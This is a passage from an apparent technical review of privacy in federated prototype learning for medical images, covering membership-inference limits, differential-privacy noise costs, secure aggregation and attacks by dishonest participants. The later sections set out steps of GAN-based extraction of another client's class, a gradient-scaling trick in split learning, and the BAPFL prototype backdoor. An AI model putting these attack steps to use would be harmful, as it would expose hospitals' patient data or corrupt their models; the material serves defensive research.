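| Office–Caltech | 0.67 and 0.51 | 3.0% and 0.4% | 0.45 and 0.27 |
| PACS | 0.56 and 0.50 | 1.9% and 0.9% | 0.26 and 0.11 |
| Digits | 0.61 and 0.55 | 6.1% and 2.9% | 0.20 and 0.15 |

At ε = 2, the noise made the attack close to useless on Office–Caltech (AUC 0.51) and PACS (0.50), and weakened it on Digits (0.58).

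Differential privacy limits these rates for every possible attack. Let *S* be the set of uploads that would make the attacker answer "member". Applying the definition to *S*, with and without the patient's photograph in the data, gives

$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR} + \delta$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. With a false positive rate of 1 per cent, an attacker can identify at most about 2.7 per cent of members at ε = 1 and 7.4 per cent at ε = 2. Applying the definition to the uploads that produce the answer "not a member" gives a second inequality, and together they limit the advantage:

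$$\text{TPR} - \text{FPR} \le \frac{e^{\varepsilon} - 1 + 2\delta}{e^{\varepsilon} + 1}$$

This limit is about 0.46 at ε = 1 and 0.76 at ε = 2. On Office–Caltech, the attack's advantage was 0.45 with no noise, so unprotected prototypes would have stayed within the ε = 1 limit. On PACS, they would also have stayed within the limit on true positives. An attack this weak can't verify that the noise meets its guarantee. The reported 2.9 per cent on Digits is slightly above the limit of 2.7, but its standard deviation was 3.8 percentage points, so it isn't evidence of a violation.

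### An advantage that may be chance

For Gaussian noise, a tighter limit is available. With the exact multiplier for ε = 1, about 16.7, and an encoder that doesn't depend on the photograph in question, the greatest possible advantage from one round's prototypes is

$$2\,\Phi\left(\frac{1}{2 \times 16.7}\right) - 1 \approx 0.024$$

Even an attacker who combines all 20 rounds can't achieve an advantage above about 0.11. Wang and colleagues attacked the rounds separately, yet they report advantages of 0.27, 0.11 and 0.15, two of which exceed that limit.

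The choice of threshold may explain much of this. The researchers chose the threshold that maximised the F1 score, which combines the share of members found with the share of flagged images that are members. If they used the same images to choose the threshold and measure the advantage, random scores would also show an advantage, especially in small classes. With the estimated class sizes, taking the best threshold for each class would give random scores an average advantage of roughly 0.25 on Office–Caltech and 0.10 on PACS. The reported figures are close to these, and the AUC, which does not depend on a threshold, was close to 0.5 on both benchmarks.

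On PACS, the attack's F1 score fell only from 0.73 to 0.71 when the clients added noise. But an attacker who calls every image a member would also score 0.71 if 55 per cent of the images were members, which is about the share that the estimated class sizes imply.

Digits is different because its AUC of 0.55 is also above the one-round limit of about 0.52. One likely reason is that the attacker uses the client's encoder, including adapters trained on the client's images, which a real FedProto server would not receive. Training can pull members closer to the centre of their class, and noise on the prototype doesn't undo that. In classes with hundreds of images, one image barely moves the mean, so the encoder probably also explains much of the AUC of 0.61 without noise. The training and test images may differ in other ways too.

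### Stronger membership tests

Wang and colleagues' distance test is weaker than it needs to be because a photograph's distance from the prototype depends mostly on how typical it is of its class. The test wrongly labels typical non-members as members and misses unusual members, even though unusual photographs influence the mean most.

Gaucher, Linder and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks*, analyse a better test. If μ is the mean for the whole population, *z* the features of the photograph and $\tilde p$ the released prototype, the attacker computes

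$$T = \langle \tilde p - \mu,\; z - \mu\rangle$$

*T* measures whether the prototype's error points in the photograph's direction. It averages zero for a photograph that wasn't used to compute the prototype, because the error is unrelated to that photograph. A photograph that was used has pulled the mean towards itself, so its score tends to be positive.

Suppose a class has 100 photographs and features with 512 independent coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1. A member's score averages 512/100, or 5.12. Without noise, outsiders' scores have a standard deviation of about 2.3, so many members stand out. If the client adds the noise for ε = 1 and 20 rounds, and the average cosine similarity between photographs is 0.5, as in the earlier example, that standard deviation rises to about 317, and a member's extra 5.12 is too small to detect.

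Azize and Basu (2024), in *How Much Does Each Datapoint Leak Your Privacy?*, work out how well the best possible test does for one particular record. For independent coordinates and large samples, its success depends on a leakage score. If every coordinate has variance *v* and the client adds noise of variance *s*² to the mean, the score is

$$m = \frac{\lVert z-\mu\rVert^2}{n\,(v + n s^2)}$$

and the greatest advantage is 2Φ(√*m*/2) − 1. In the example, it is about 0.74 without noise and less than 0.01 with it. Real features are correlated, so they behave as if they had fewer than 512 coordinates, and the advantage without noise would be smaller. Still, this comparison gives the noise much more to prevent than Wang and colleagues' distance test did.

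According to the formula, leakage without noise grows with the square of a record's distance from the average, so a patient with an unusual retina is easier to detect than one with a typical retina.

Gaucher and colleagues prove that the correlation test works however the client adds its noise, as long as the released mean is accurate enough. For Gaussian data with more coordinates (*d*) than records (*n*), the attack succeeds when the typical error in each coordinate is well below √*d*/*n*, measured in standard deviations of the features. It then identifies at least one member with high probability, and wrongly flags any given non-member with probability at most 1/(2*n*). So no choice of noise can keep a small class's prototype very accurate and also hide its members.

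In the example, √*d*/*n* is about 0.23, while the calibrated noise has a standard deviation of about 14. The noise is larger partly because it has to protect 20 rounds and allow for the worst possible record. A hospital could probably stop this particular test with less noise, but it would not have the ε = 1 guarantee.

The attacker also has to know the population mean or estimate it from similar images. *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing* (2025) treats these reference samples as a resource that an attacker may not have enough of. Public collections of retinal photographs would provide some, though images from another clinic's camera might give a poor estimate.

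### A second test, on medical data

Sk and colleagues tested membership inference on prototypes made from chest X-rays and heart recordings. Each client divided its examples of a class into four fixed groups, clipped the 64-number feature vectors, and released one noisy mean per group. Fixed groups avoid the problem of one record changing the clusters. The clients released these means once, after training, and the researchers repeated the attack 100 times:

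| Release | AUC |
|---|---|
| No noise | 0.623 |
| ε = 8 | 0.509 |
| ε = 4 | 0.507 |
| ε = 2 | 0.503 |
| ε = 1 | 0.502 |

Noise reduced the AUC in every repetition. But at ε = 8, where the formal limit on the advantage is 0.999, the attack was already close to guessing. This could mean that ε = 8 is enough in practice, or that the attack is poor at using what the prototypes reveal. The experiment doesn't show which is true, so it is little help to hospitals choosing between ε = 1 and ε = 8.

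Two methods of attacking the encoder, which the clients had trained without noise, reached AUCs of 0.585 and 0.554. An attacker would therefore do better to target the encoder than prototypes protected at ε = 1.

### Limits on reconstruction

Differential privacy also limits how often an attacker can reconstruct a photograph. Balle and colleagues assume a very well-informed attacker, who knows every other record in the data and how likely each possible image was beforehand. Let κ be the success rate of the best guess the attacker could make without seeing the release. "Success" means getting within some chosen distance of the private image. If δ is zero, seeing the release can raise the success rate to at most κe<sup>ε</sup>. For Gaussian noise with a total privacy loss of ρ, the limit is

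$$\exp\left(-\left(\sqrt{\ln(1/\kappa)} - \sqrt{\rho}\right)^2\right)$$

provided ρ is less than ln(1/κ). With δ = 0.00001, zero-concentrated accounting gives a ρ of about 0.021 for ε = 1 and 1.05 for ε = 8:

| Success rate without the prototypes | Highest rate with prototypes at ε = 1 | Highest rate at ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | About 3 in a million | About 7 in 10,000 |
| 1% | 1.8% | 28% |
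| 50% | 62% | No useful limit |

Protection therefore depends on what the attacker already knows. Even at ε = 8, an attacker with only a general idea of what retinas look like has almost no chance of reconstructing a detailed photograph. But if the attacker has narrowed the patient's photograph down to two candidates, choosing between them is much like membership inference, and ε = 8 doesn't usefully limit the attacker's chance of success.

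Balle and colleagues saw a similar result on MNIST, where training classifiers with differential privacy stopped their reconstruction attack even at a large ε, with a negligible loss of accuracy. At stricter privacy settings, the attack produced realistic digits that were entirely wrong. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (2023) derives tighter limits on reconstruction from the training algorithm's settings, and finds that two algorithms with the same ε can differ in how well they resist it.

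For prototypes, noise blocks the subtraction attack that averaging alone could not. An attacker who knows every other photograph in a class multiplies the noisy prototype by *n* and subtracts the known features:

$$n\tilde p - \big(f(x_1) + \cdots + f(x_{n-1})\big) = f(x_n) + n\xi$$

where ξ is the noise and all the features are clipped. Multiplying by *n* cancels the benefit of averaging. With 512 coordinates and the noise for ε = 1 over 20 rounds, the remaining noise is about 990 times as long as the longest possible feature vector, whatever the class size. The same noise that leaves a class of 700 recognisable hides each of its members just as well as it would in a class of seven.

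### Combining rounds

An attacker can also average the prototypes from all 20 rounds. If the encoder and data stay the same and each upload has fresh noise, averaging divides the length of the noise by √20, or about 4.5. The noise in the subtraction attack would still be about 220 times as long as a clipped vector, so the last patient remains well hidden. The privacy accounting already covers this attack because it adds up the privacy loss over all rounds.

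The class averages would become much clearer, however. In the match-rate model above, averaging 20 rounds at ε = 1 raises the predicted rate from 15 to 39 per cent on Office–Caltech and from 53 to almost 100 per cent on PACS. The adapters in Wang and colleagues' experiments change between rounds, which would make averaging less effective, but their single-round results may still understate what an attacker could learn about a class by averaging several rounds.

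Attackers could also adapt the search to the noise by looking for the most plausible clean prototype rather than the closest match to the noisy one, using an image generator to rule out unrealistic pictures. Wang et al., Chennoufi et al., and Sk et al. did not test this kind of attack. The limits on membership inference and reconstruction also apply to it if it uses only uploads that the guarantee covers.

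## What the noise costs in accuracy, and how the cost can be lowered

In published tests, adding noise to prototypes has usually lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because the smallest losses come from noise with no privacy guarantee, and the clients in the main tests of noise calibrated to guarantee privacy may have had little need for the shared prototypes. Calibrated noise can hide almost everything other hospitals could learn from a small class's prototype, unless the hospitals release prototypes rarely or combine them before anyone sees them.

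### Measured losses

Zhang and colleagues tested noise on MPFT's class means with 50 DomainNet classes, giving each client one style of image:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Accuracy on other clients' styles | Accuracy on the client's own style |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8% | 78.1% |
| 0.005 | 80.8% | 78.2% |
| 0.01 (the recommended amount) | 80.6% | 78.1% |
| 0.05 | 80.8% | 78.1% |
| 0.1 | 80.7% | 77.5% |
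| 0.5 | 79.0% | 74.4% |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a little noise can even improve the model by reducing bias between datasets, but the improvements are at most about 0.1 points and could easily be due to chance.

None of these settings has a formal privacy guarantee, because MPFT doesn't limit the length of its features. If clients scaled every feature vector to length 1, noise of 0.1 would give ε = 1 for a class of 100 images, and noise of 0.5 would give the same ε for a class of about 20. These figures suggest that a single upload could have a formal guarantee with an acceptable loss of accuracy, unless MPFT's features are normally longer than 1, in which case scaling them down would make the same noise more damaging than it was in the test.

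*Taming Cross-Domain Representation Variance in Federated Prototype Learning with Heterogeneous Data Domains* reports separately how much noise on prototypes and DP-SGD reduce accuracy. Without either, its system, FedPLVM, averaged 69.25 per cent accuracy on five collections of digit images. Noise on the prototypes alone lowered this by 0.77 points, DP-SGD alone by 2.45, and both together by 3.05. The prototype noise had almost no effect on MNIST, but it lowered accuracy on SVHN, a harder collection, from 42.1 to 40.1 per cent.

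Here DP-SGD satisfies ε = 4 for the model weights, but the prototype noise has a standard deviation of only 0.005 and no stated ε. Even if every feature vector had length at most 1, a prototype averaging five images would need about 700 times as much noise to reach ε = 4 over 50 rounds. The 0.77-point loss therefore comes from noise far too small to give the prototypes that level of differential privacy.

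| System and data | Without noise | With noise | What the formal guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPFT on DomainNet, other clients' styles | 80.8% | 79.0% at the largest noise | Nothing |
| FedPLVM on digits, noise on prototypes | 69.25% | 68.48% | Nothing |
| FedPLVM on digits, DP-SGD | 69.25% | 66.80% | Model weights, at ε = 4 |
| FedPLVM on digits, both | 69.25% | 66.20% | Model weights, at ε = 4 |
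| FedDP-PALD on medical data | AUC 0.975 | AUC 0.906 | Released prototype means |
| FedProto on Office–Caltech, in Wang and colleagues' tests | Not reported | 90.8% at ε = 1 | Prototypes, but not leakage through the adapters |

The medical result comes from Sk and colleagues, who trained a generator on the noisy prototypes and then trained a classifier on the feature vectors it produced. They compared this classifier with one trained on real feature vectors, so the difference of 0.07 includes losses from both the generator and the noise.

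### Why a small loss can mislead

Wang and colleagues compare ordinary Gaussian noise with their own method. They give no score for the same systems without noise or for clients that train alone, so a reader can't tell how much the noise lowered accuracy or whether sharing the prototypes was worthwhile.

Some results suggest that FedProto hardly used the shared prototypes. On Office–Caltech, calibrated noise for ε = 1 would be at least 37 times as long as the longest possible prototype, yet accuracy was 90.8 per cent. Halving ε doubles the noise, but it lowered FedProto's accuracy by only 1.2 points on Office–Caltech, 0.3 on Digits and 0.2 on PACS. When Wang and colleagues raised the number of coordinates on PACS from 256 to 1,024, which doubles the noise's length relative to the longest possible prototype, accuracy rose slightly, from 90.8 to 91.1 per cent.

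FedPCL was much more sensitive to the noise. It uses prototypes more directly, to pull each image's features towards its own class and away from the others. When ε fell from 1 to 0.5, its accuracy dropped by 9.7 points on Digits and 5.8 on PACS.

The pretrained encoder probably explains most of FedProto's accuracy. The FedPLVM paper tested FedProto without noise on the same four sources as Office–Caltech, using a small ResNet10 and 100 training images per client. FedProto averaged 55.5 per cent, against 53.1 for FedAvg. Wang and colleagues' noisy version, which used a pretrained vision transformer, scored 35 points higher than FedProto did without noise. The training sets also differed, but prototypes added only about two points over FedAvg in the test without noise.

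Wang and colleagues also tested each client only on its own kind of data, where it has least need of help. Zhang and colleagues' tests without noise show how much this matters:

| Training method on PACS | Client's own style | Other clients' styles |
|---|---|---|
| Each client alone | 99.8% | 65.5% |
| FedProto | 99.6% | 86.3% |
| MPFT with class means | 97.0% | 94.9% |

A client that shared nothing would have scored best on images in its own style. Heavy noise could ruin every prototype without lowering a client's accuracy on those images, but the client would lose most of what it could learn about unfamiliar ones.

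MPFT's loss on DomainNet also looks larger when compared with the benefit of sharing. Clients that trained alone scored 73.6 per cent on other styles. MPFT scored 7.2 points higher, and the largest noise removed a quarter of that gain. A stricter baseline is the pretrained model after hardly any training. In a test with 18 clients, the best model from FedProx, a variant of FedAvg, came from round 0 and scored 76.9 per cent. MPFT gained only about four points over that model, and the noise removed nearly half of them.

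*Prompt Estimation from Prototypes for Federated Prompt Tuning of Vision Transformers* (Yashwanth, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reports that Laplace noise on the prototypes had "minimal impact" on accuracy. In this method, clients keep a pretrained transformer fixed and learn prompts, which are extra vectors inserted among the network's inputs. Each class has its own prompt, and the client mixes these prompts for each image, weighting each one by how close the image's features are to the class prototype and how common the class is in the client's data.

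In one of the main tests, each client held only 10 of CIFAR-100's 100 classes. The class frequencies alone would rule out the other 90, which may be why noise on the prototypes mattered so little. The design is useful because the model can fall back on information that never leaves the client. But clients also upload prompt updates, which noise on the prototypes doesn't protect.

### Giving useful coordinates less noise

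Ordinary Gaussian noise treats every coordinate of a prototype alike, though some separate the classes much better than others. Wang and colleagues therefore add less noise to the most useful coordinates and more to the rest. For each client, their method works like this:

1. The client scores each coordinate *j* by comparing how much it varies between classes with how much it varies within them:

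$$S_j = \frac{V_j^{\text{between}}/(C-1)}{V_j^{\text{within}}/(N-C)+\zeta}$$

Here *C* is the number of classes, *N* is the number of images the client has, and ζ is a positive constant that prevents division by zero. The two *V* terms are sums of squared differences. A high score means that values are similar within each class and differ between classes.

2. The client caps each score at *H* = 0.1, adds Laplace noise, and selects the top fifth of the coordinates. With 512 coordinates, this gives a group *A* of 103 and a group *B* of 409. The selection uses a tenth of the total ε.

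3. It clips the two parts of each feature vector separately. The limits are *R*√(*d*<sub>A</sub>/*d*) and *R*√(*d*<sub>B</sub>/*d*), where *d*<sub>A</sub>, *d*<sub>B</sub> and *d* are the numbers of coordinates in *A*, in *B* and altogether. The whole vector still can't be longer than *R*.

4. It averages the clipped vectors and adds Gaussian noise with a different multiplier for each group.

Let σ<sub>ref</sub> be the multiplier that ordinary noise would need for the remaining nine-tenths of ε. The new method keeps the same guarantee if

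$$\left(\frac{\sigma_{\text{ref}}}{\sigma_A}\right)^2+\left(\frac{\sigma_{\text{ref}}}{\sigma_B}\right)^2\le 1$$

The condition works because the privacy losses of the two groups add up. Changing one photograph can move group *A* by at most its sensitivity, so this group adds at most 1/(2σ<sub>A</sub>²) to the privacy loss ρ in each round. Group *B* adds at most 1/(2σ<sub>B</sub>²), and the condition keeps the total within the limit for ordinary noise. The earlier problem of adapters trained on the same patients remains.

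With Wang and colleagues' settings, the selected coordinates get about 61 per cent as much noise as under the ordinary method at the same total ε, and the others get 171 per cent as much. The noise vector becomes about 56 per cent longer, so the method is worthwhile only if it selects the right coordinates.

### Whether the selection can find them

The claimed sensitivity of the scores is correct. A capped score always lies between 0 and *H*, so replacing one photograph can't change it by more than *H*. The noise formula for the selection is also sound. If every score moves by at most *H*, adding 2*H* to the noise on each selected coordinate is enough to keep the same group on top. With Laplace noise of scale λ, this changes the probability by a factor of at most e<sup>2*H*/λ</sup> for each selected coordinate. Over all the selected coordinates and *T* rounds, the scale therefore has to be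 at least

$$\lambda = \frac{2d_A H T}{\varepsilon_1} = \frac{2\times103\times0.1\times20}{0.1} = 4{,}120$$

where ε<sub>1</sub> is the selection's share of ε. The scores themselves can't exceed 0.1. At this scale, a coordinate with the highest possible score is only about 0.002 per cent more likely to be chosen than one with a score of zero, so the choice is almost random. Raising *H* wouldn't help, because the noise rises with it. Even with one round and the whole ε = 1 spent on the selection, the difference would be only about 0.5 per cent.

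Another problem is that a cap of 0.1 would give nearly every coordinate the same score before the client added any noise. If ζ is small, even a coordinate unrelated to the classes should score about 1, because its variation between classes is then just what chance would produce.

Other results are consistent with a nearly random selection. The inversion attack matched prototypes to the right class about equally often under both methods, but a method that preserved more class information should have made the class easier to recognise. On PACS with 512 coordinates, accuracy was 92.3 per cent when the selection received 5 per cent of the budget, and 92.7 per cent when it received 10 or 20 per cent.

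### Training features towards the clipping length

Wang and colleagues also change how the clients train. The noise depends on the clipping threshold *R*, so a feature vector much shorter than *R* gets more noise than its length warrants, while clipping distorts a much longer one. During training, the client rescales each feature vector *z* to

$$\hat z = \frac{R}{\lVert z\rVert+\gamma R}\,z$$

with γ = 0.05. A vector of length 0.5*R* grows to 0.91*R*, and one of length 10*R* shrinks to 0.995*R*. Unlike ordinary clipping, this formula changes smoothly, which suits gradient training.

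Training can counteract the rescaling by making the features ever longer and the classifier weights larger. To discourage this, the client keeps a second classifier, the teacher, whose weights are a slowly moving average of the main classifier's. The teacher receives the original features, while the main classifier receives the rescaled ones. Training then penalizes the main classifier when its predictions differ from the teacher's. Wang and colleagues found that feature lengths settled near *R* with this penalty.

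The full method improved average accuracy in all six prototype systems on all three benchmarks at ε = 1. For FedProto, it raised accuracy on Digits from 94.4 to 96.1 per cent. Wang and colleagues also tested the two parts separately with FedProto:

| Method at ε = 1 | Office–Caltech | PACS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary noise | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| Unequal noise only | 93.1% | 91.9% |
| Length training only | 92.9% | 91.9% |
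| Both | 93.4% | 92.7% |

Chance is unlikely to explain all of these gains because they are consistent in direction, but it is hard to explain why unequal noise helps if the selection is nearly random. The code may add less selection noise than the formula requires, in which case the guarantee would not hold. Clipping the two groups separately might also help. Length training may just be a good regulariser, since making a classifier agree with an average of its past versions can improve training even without privacy noise. Wang and colleagues didn't test either part without noise.

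Some of the differences also amount to only a few images. If the researchers held out a fifth of DSLR's 157 photographs for testing, misclassifying one more photograph lowers that client's accuracy by about 3.2 points and the four-client average by about 0.8 points.

On CIFAR-10, where Wang and colleagues gave 20 clients different mixes of classes, the results were less consistent. Length training raised FPL's accuracy from 69.1 to 80.1 per cent at one level of imbalance, but lowered FedPLVM's from 87.2 to 82.8 per cent at another. It adds only about 8 per cent to the time per round, so hospitals could reasonably try it. They shouldn't rely on it for small classes, though, because even a perfect feature length can't make a prototype longer than *R*, and the calibrated noise may be many times longer than that.

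### Releasing less

Hospitals can reduce the accuracy loss more reliably by reducing the noise they need. For ε = 1, releasing prototypes once instead of 20 times cuts the noise multiplier from 21.9 to 4.9. A fixed public encoder makes a single release practical, because the features don't change and later rounds would add little. Larger classes and shorter feature vectors also help.

Sk and colleagues' system combines these choices, using two broad classes, 64-number features and a single release. With zero-concentrated accounting at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the noise would be as long as the longest possible prototype when each group has about 80 records, compared with about 990 records for 512-number features and 20 rounds. However, merging diagnoses into two classes limits what a doctor can learn from the model, and shorter feature vectors may lose details that separate similar diseases.

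The way the server uses the prototypes may also affect accuracy. In Wang and colleagues' tests with ordinary noise at ε = 1, the two most accurate systems on every benchmark were MPFT and FedTGP, which both use the noisy prototypes for training on the server. This training can smooth out some of the noise without weakening the privacy guarantee, but the systems differ in other ways that may also explain their accuracy.

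### Sharing the noise through secure aggregation

When each hospital protects its own prototype, it adds enough noise to hide a patient without relying on the other hospitals' noise. The server's average then contains more noise than is needed to hide a patient. Secure aggregation could avoid this by letting the server see only the total across hospitals, so that each hospital can add less noise.

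Suppose *M* hospitals hold images of the same class. Each sums its clipped feature vectors and adds noise with standard deviation

$$\frac{2R\sigma}{\sqrt{M}}$$

The variances add, so the total has noise with standard deviation 2*R*σ, enough to protect any one patient at the chosen ε. The server divides by the total number of images to get the global prototype. If each hospital added the full noise, the total would have √*M* times as much.

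In the earlier example of 20 hospitals with 100 photographs each, averaging separately protected prototypes left noise with a length of about 22. Secure aggregation would reduce the noise to about 5, half the length of the longest possible prototype.

This reduction in noise depends on the hospitals adding the noise they promised. Each hospital also knows its own noise and can subtract it from the global prototype, so the others must add enough to keep the privacy guarantee against one curious hospital. With 20 hospitals, each has to add about 2.6 per cent more noise, but with two, each has to add the full amount and the reduction disappears. The protocol also has to allow for hospitals that drop out during a round, because their noise will be missing from the total. Secure aggregation usually works on whole numbers, so the features have to be rounded and the noise has to be discrete.

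It also requires a system that needs only totals. FedProto's class averages fit this requirement well. MPFT doesn't meet it, because its server trains on each client's prototypes separately. Zhang and colleagues deliberately avoid averaging because the average of a photograph prototype and a sketch prototype may resemble neither.

### Substitute prototypes

*FedHide* (Park and Yun, 2024) instead has each client share a substitute for its prototype that lies near other clients' prototypes. In its setting, each client holds a single class, such as one person's face or voice. Each client trains to keep its prototype away from the others, so it needs their approximate positions.

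Let *w* be the client's true prototype, scaled to length 1. The client finds the *K* shared substitutes closest to *w*, averages them, and scales the average to length 1 to get *m*. It then shares

$$\bar w = \frac{\alpha w+(1-\alpha)m}{\lVert\alpha w+(1-\alpha)m\rVert}$$

With α = 0.01, the substitute consists almost entirely of other clients' vectors. Park and Yun measure leakage as the share of substitutes that are closer to their owner's true prototype than to anyone else's. These are their results on CIFAR-100, with 100 clients:

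| What the client shares | Accuracy | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| True prototype, with the server only | 57.8% | 100% |
| True prototype plus noise of 0.1 | 46.5% | 98.2% |
| True prototype plus noise of 0.2 | 24.7% | 59.9% |
| True prototype plus noise of 0.5 | 14.4% | 13.3% |
| FedHide, α = 0.1 and *K* = 10 | 57.5% | 39.2% |
| FedHide, α = 0.01 and *K* = 20 | 57.6% | 4.3% |

The direction in which a prototype is changed seems to affect accuracy more than the size of the change. With the strongest FedHide setting, the average cosine similarity between true and shared prototypes was 0.12. Gaussian noise of 0.4 gave a similar 0.11, but only 15.1 per cent accuracy. In 512 dimensions, random noise is nearly perpendicular to almost every other vector, so the other clients learn very little by avoiding the noisy prototype. FedHide's substitutes stay in the part of the feature space that real classes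 occupy.

The method reduced accuracy more in tests on people the model hadn't seen in training. With the strongest setting, the equal error rate (the error at the threshold where false matches and false rejections are equally common) rose from 12.3 to 15.0 per cent for voices and from 9.5 to 12.9 per cent for faces.

FedHide has no differential privacy guarantee, and its low leakage scores assume an attacker who simply looks for the nearest match. The substitute contains no random noise. An attacker who works out which neighbours the client used can calculate *m* and rearrange the formula:

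$$w = \frac{c\,\bar w-(1-\alpha)m}{\alpha}$$

The scaling factor *c* is unknown, but because *w* has length 1, *c* has at most two possible values. Park and Yun warn that an attacker who watches the exchanges might recover the true prototype by solving equations of this kind. Clients also upload their model weights without noise. For patient data, FedHide is a promising way to keep prototypes useful, but it doesn't replace calibrated noise.

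### Rare classes

Noise reduces accuracy mainly for rare diseases. A hospital with 1,000 photographs of healthy retinas and 10 of a rare disease has to add 100 times as much noise to the rare prototype as to the healthy one. Average accuracy can hide this loss, because a model that misses all ten rare cases and gets everything else right still scores 99 per cent. According to Sk and colleagues, Wahdany and others studied how privacy noise affects minority-class performance in 2025, using private prototypes and imbalanced data.

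Wang and colleagues report accuracy for each client but not for each class. The closest evidence is the result for DSLR, the Office–Caltech client with the least data. Under ordinary noise at ε = 1, FedPCL scored 64.5 per cent on DSLR and at least 92 per cent on the other three clients. DSLR's small training set would lower its score even without noise, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of noise alone.

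The server can make the noise worse by giving every client equal weight, as Yashwanth and colleagues' averaging rule does. Suppose one hospital has 200 photographs of a disease and another has 10, and both add calibrated noise. In a simple average, most of the noise comes from the small hospital. Weighting by the number of photographs, as FedProto does, leaves about a seventh as much noise, but it requires either public class sizes or noisy counts.

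A hospital could instead use less noise for rare classes. For a single release, it would have to raise ε to about 12 to give a class of 10 the same noise that a class of 100 has at ε = 1. Patients with rare diseases, who are often the easiest to identify, would then have the weakest protection.

Pooling is a better option when several hospitals have seen the disease. If 20 hospitals have 10 photographs each, the noise one hospital adds to a single release at ε = 1 is 22 times as long as the longest possible prototype. Averaging 20 separately protected prototypes reduces this to about 5 times, and secure aggregation with shared noise reduces it to about 1.1 times. Neither method helps if one hospital holds the only ten cases.

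## Participants who send false features or prototypes

Pooling prototypes across hospitals works only if the hospitals upload genuine ones. A dishonest participant can send false data to learn what another hospital's images look like, or to make other hospitals' models misclassify images of its choosing. The noise that honest hospitals add protects their own patients' records, but it doesn't restrict what a dishonest participant sends, and it can make false uploads harder to spot.

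### Drawing out another participant's class

Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz (2017), in *Deep Models Under the GAN*, showed how an ordinary participant in federated learning can generate images of a class that only someone else holds. The attacker knows the class names and the network's architecture, as every participant does. It secretly trains a generator *G*, a network that turns random numbers *r* into an image. Once the shared model has become reasonably accurate, the attacker does the following in each round:

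1. It downloads the shared model and keeps a copy.
2. It trains the generator to make images that the copy assigns to the target class *a*. If $C_a$ is the probability that the copy gives to class *a*, the generator learns to reduce

$$L_G = -\log C_a(G(r))$$

3. It labels the generated images as a different class, *c*, and adds them to its own training data.
4. It trains on this data and uploads its update in the normal way.

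The false label makes the victim reveal more. The shared model learns to put the generated images in class *c*, so the victim's training has to find finer differences between them and its real images of class *a*. The victim unknowingly adds those differences to the shared model, which the attacker uses as a discriminator to improve the generator.

In the MNIST test, the victim held the digits 0 to 4 and the attacker held 5 to 9. The generator produced recognisable examples of the victim's digits, even when the participants exchanged only 10 per cent of the model's parameters. The generator began to work well when the shared model reached about 80 per cent accuracy, and the false labels made the images clearer. In a second test, 40 honest participants each held photographs of one person from the AT&T face dataset, and the attacker generated a good likeness of its target without having any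 photographs.

These images are typical examples of a class, not particular records. The attacker never receives the features of a single image, as a hijacking server does, so it can't tell which images the victim has. Whether a typical example is harmful depends on the class. It shows a person's face if the class is one person, but roughly what a textbook would show if the class is a common eye disease. Hitaj and colleagues accept that people may disagree about which of these results violate privacy.

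They also argue that record-level differential privacy can't stop the attack. Their experiments are weak evidence for this, because the model learned only with privacy budgets of 10 and 100 per parameter, which are far too large to give a useful guarantee. At 0.01, both the generator and the training failed. The argument is stronger than the experiments, because the look of a class comes from all its photographs rather than any single one. With δ at zero, a guarantee of ε = 1 for each of a person's ten AT&T photographs weakens to ε = 10 for the whole set. An attacker trying to tell whether training used that set or a substitute could then be up to 99.995 per cent confident.

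Client-level privacy with a small ε would protect a person whose photographs are all on one client, but it wouldn't hide the typical appearance of a disease that many hospitals have seen, which a useful diagnostic model has to learn anyway. Secure aggregation doesn't help either, because the attacker works from the combined model that every participant receives. Sariyildiz, Cinbis and Ayday built a classifier to resist the attack.

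FedProto exposes less to an attacker because clients don't share a classifier. A participant could still look for images whose features match a global prototype, but this is ordinary prototype inversion, which needs an encoder similar to the one the other clients used.

### The same attack in split learning

Pasquini and colleagues showed that splitting the network does not prevent this attack, although some researchers had suggested it would. They used the U-shaped protocol with an honest server. The attacker feeds generated images through the whole network and uses the returned gradient to train its generator.

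The difficulty is that the server also learns from every batch. When the attacker trains the generator, it labels the fakes as the target class, and the server's layers would learn to accept them as genuine. The attacker therefore multiplies its gradient *g* by a tiny number *a* before sending it. If *J* is the matrix of derivatives of the server's output with respect to its input, the server returns

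$$J^{\top}(a\,g) = a\,J^{\top}g$$

The attacker divides by *a* to recover the full training signal for its generator. The server's update shrinks by the same factor, so its layers hardly change. Pasquini and colleagues set *a* to 0.00001. The attacker alternates these steps with ordinary training on the falsely labelled images, which needs to change the server's layers.

The simulation ran for 10,000 iterations with ten honest clients and one attacker. On both MNIST and AT&T, the generator produced recognisable examples of the target classes. As in the original paper, the evidence is a set of sample pictures. The server could look for unusually small gradients, but images the model already classifies confidently also produce them. An attacker can use a larger *a* to be less conspicuous, but this weakens the attack somewhat.

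### Planting a backdoor through prototypes

A participant can also give other clients' models a backdoor that responds to a hidden trigger. In split learning, it can do so by altering the features it sends. *ProtoGuard-SL* (2026) describes an earlier attack, VILLAIN, that tunes malicious features to avoid detection and does not change the raw inputs. *SecureSplit* (2026) proposes that the server filter out suspicious feature vectors, assuming that most of the training data are genuine.

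Ordinary backdoors work badly when clients share only prototypes. *BAPFL* (Zeng, Lou and colleagues, 2025) reports that a standard attack on MNIST succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time in federated learning but only about 10 to 20 per cent of the time in FedProto. The paper gives two reasons. First, prototypes influence a client's encoder, but the client trains its final classification layer on its own data, and that layer blocks much of the attack. Second, many clients have no examples of the attacker's target class, so their models never learn to predict it. The attack succeeded more often when the researchers gave every client examples of that class.

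The BAPFL attack manipulates both the prototypes and the trigger. Malicious clients upload prototypes that pull each global prototype away from the features of images containing the trigger. Honest clients train towards the global prototypes, so their features for normal images also move away from those of triggered images. The attacker also adjusts the trigger so that triggered images have features close to the global prototype of the target class. It prepares a separate trigger for each possible target class to handle clients that hold only some of the classes.

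In the main tests, 20 clients trained with FedProto. These are the results when the attacker controlled 10 per cent of them:

| Data | Success of an earlier distributed attack | With shifted prototypes added | BAPFL | Accuracy on normal images, earlier attack and BAPFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 39% | 62% | 87% | 97.6% and 98.0% |
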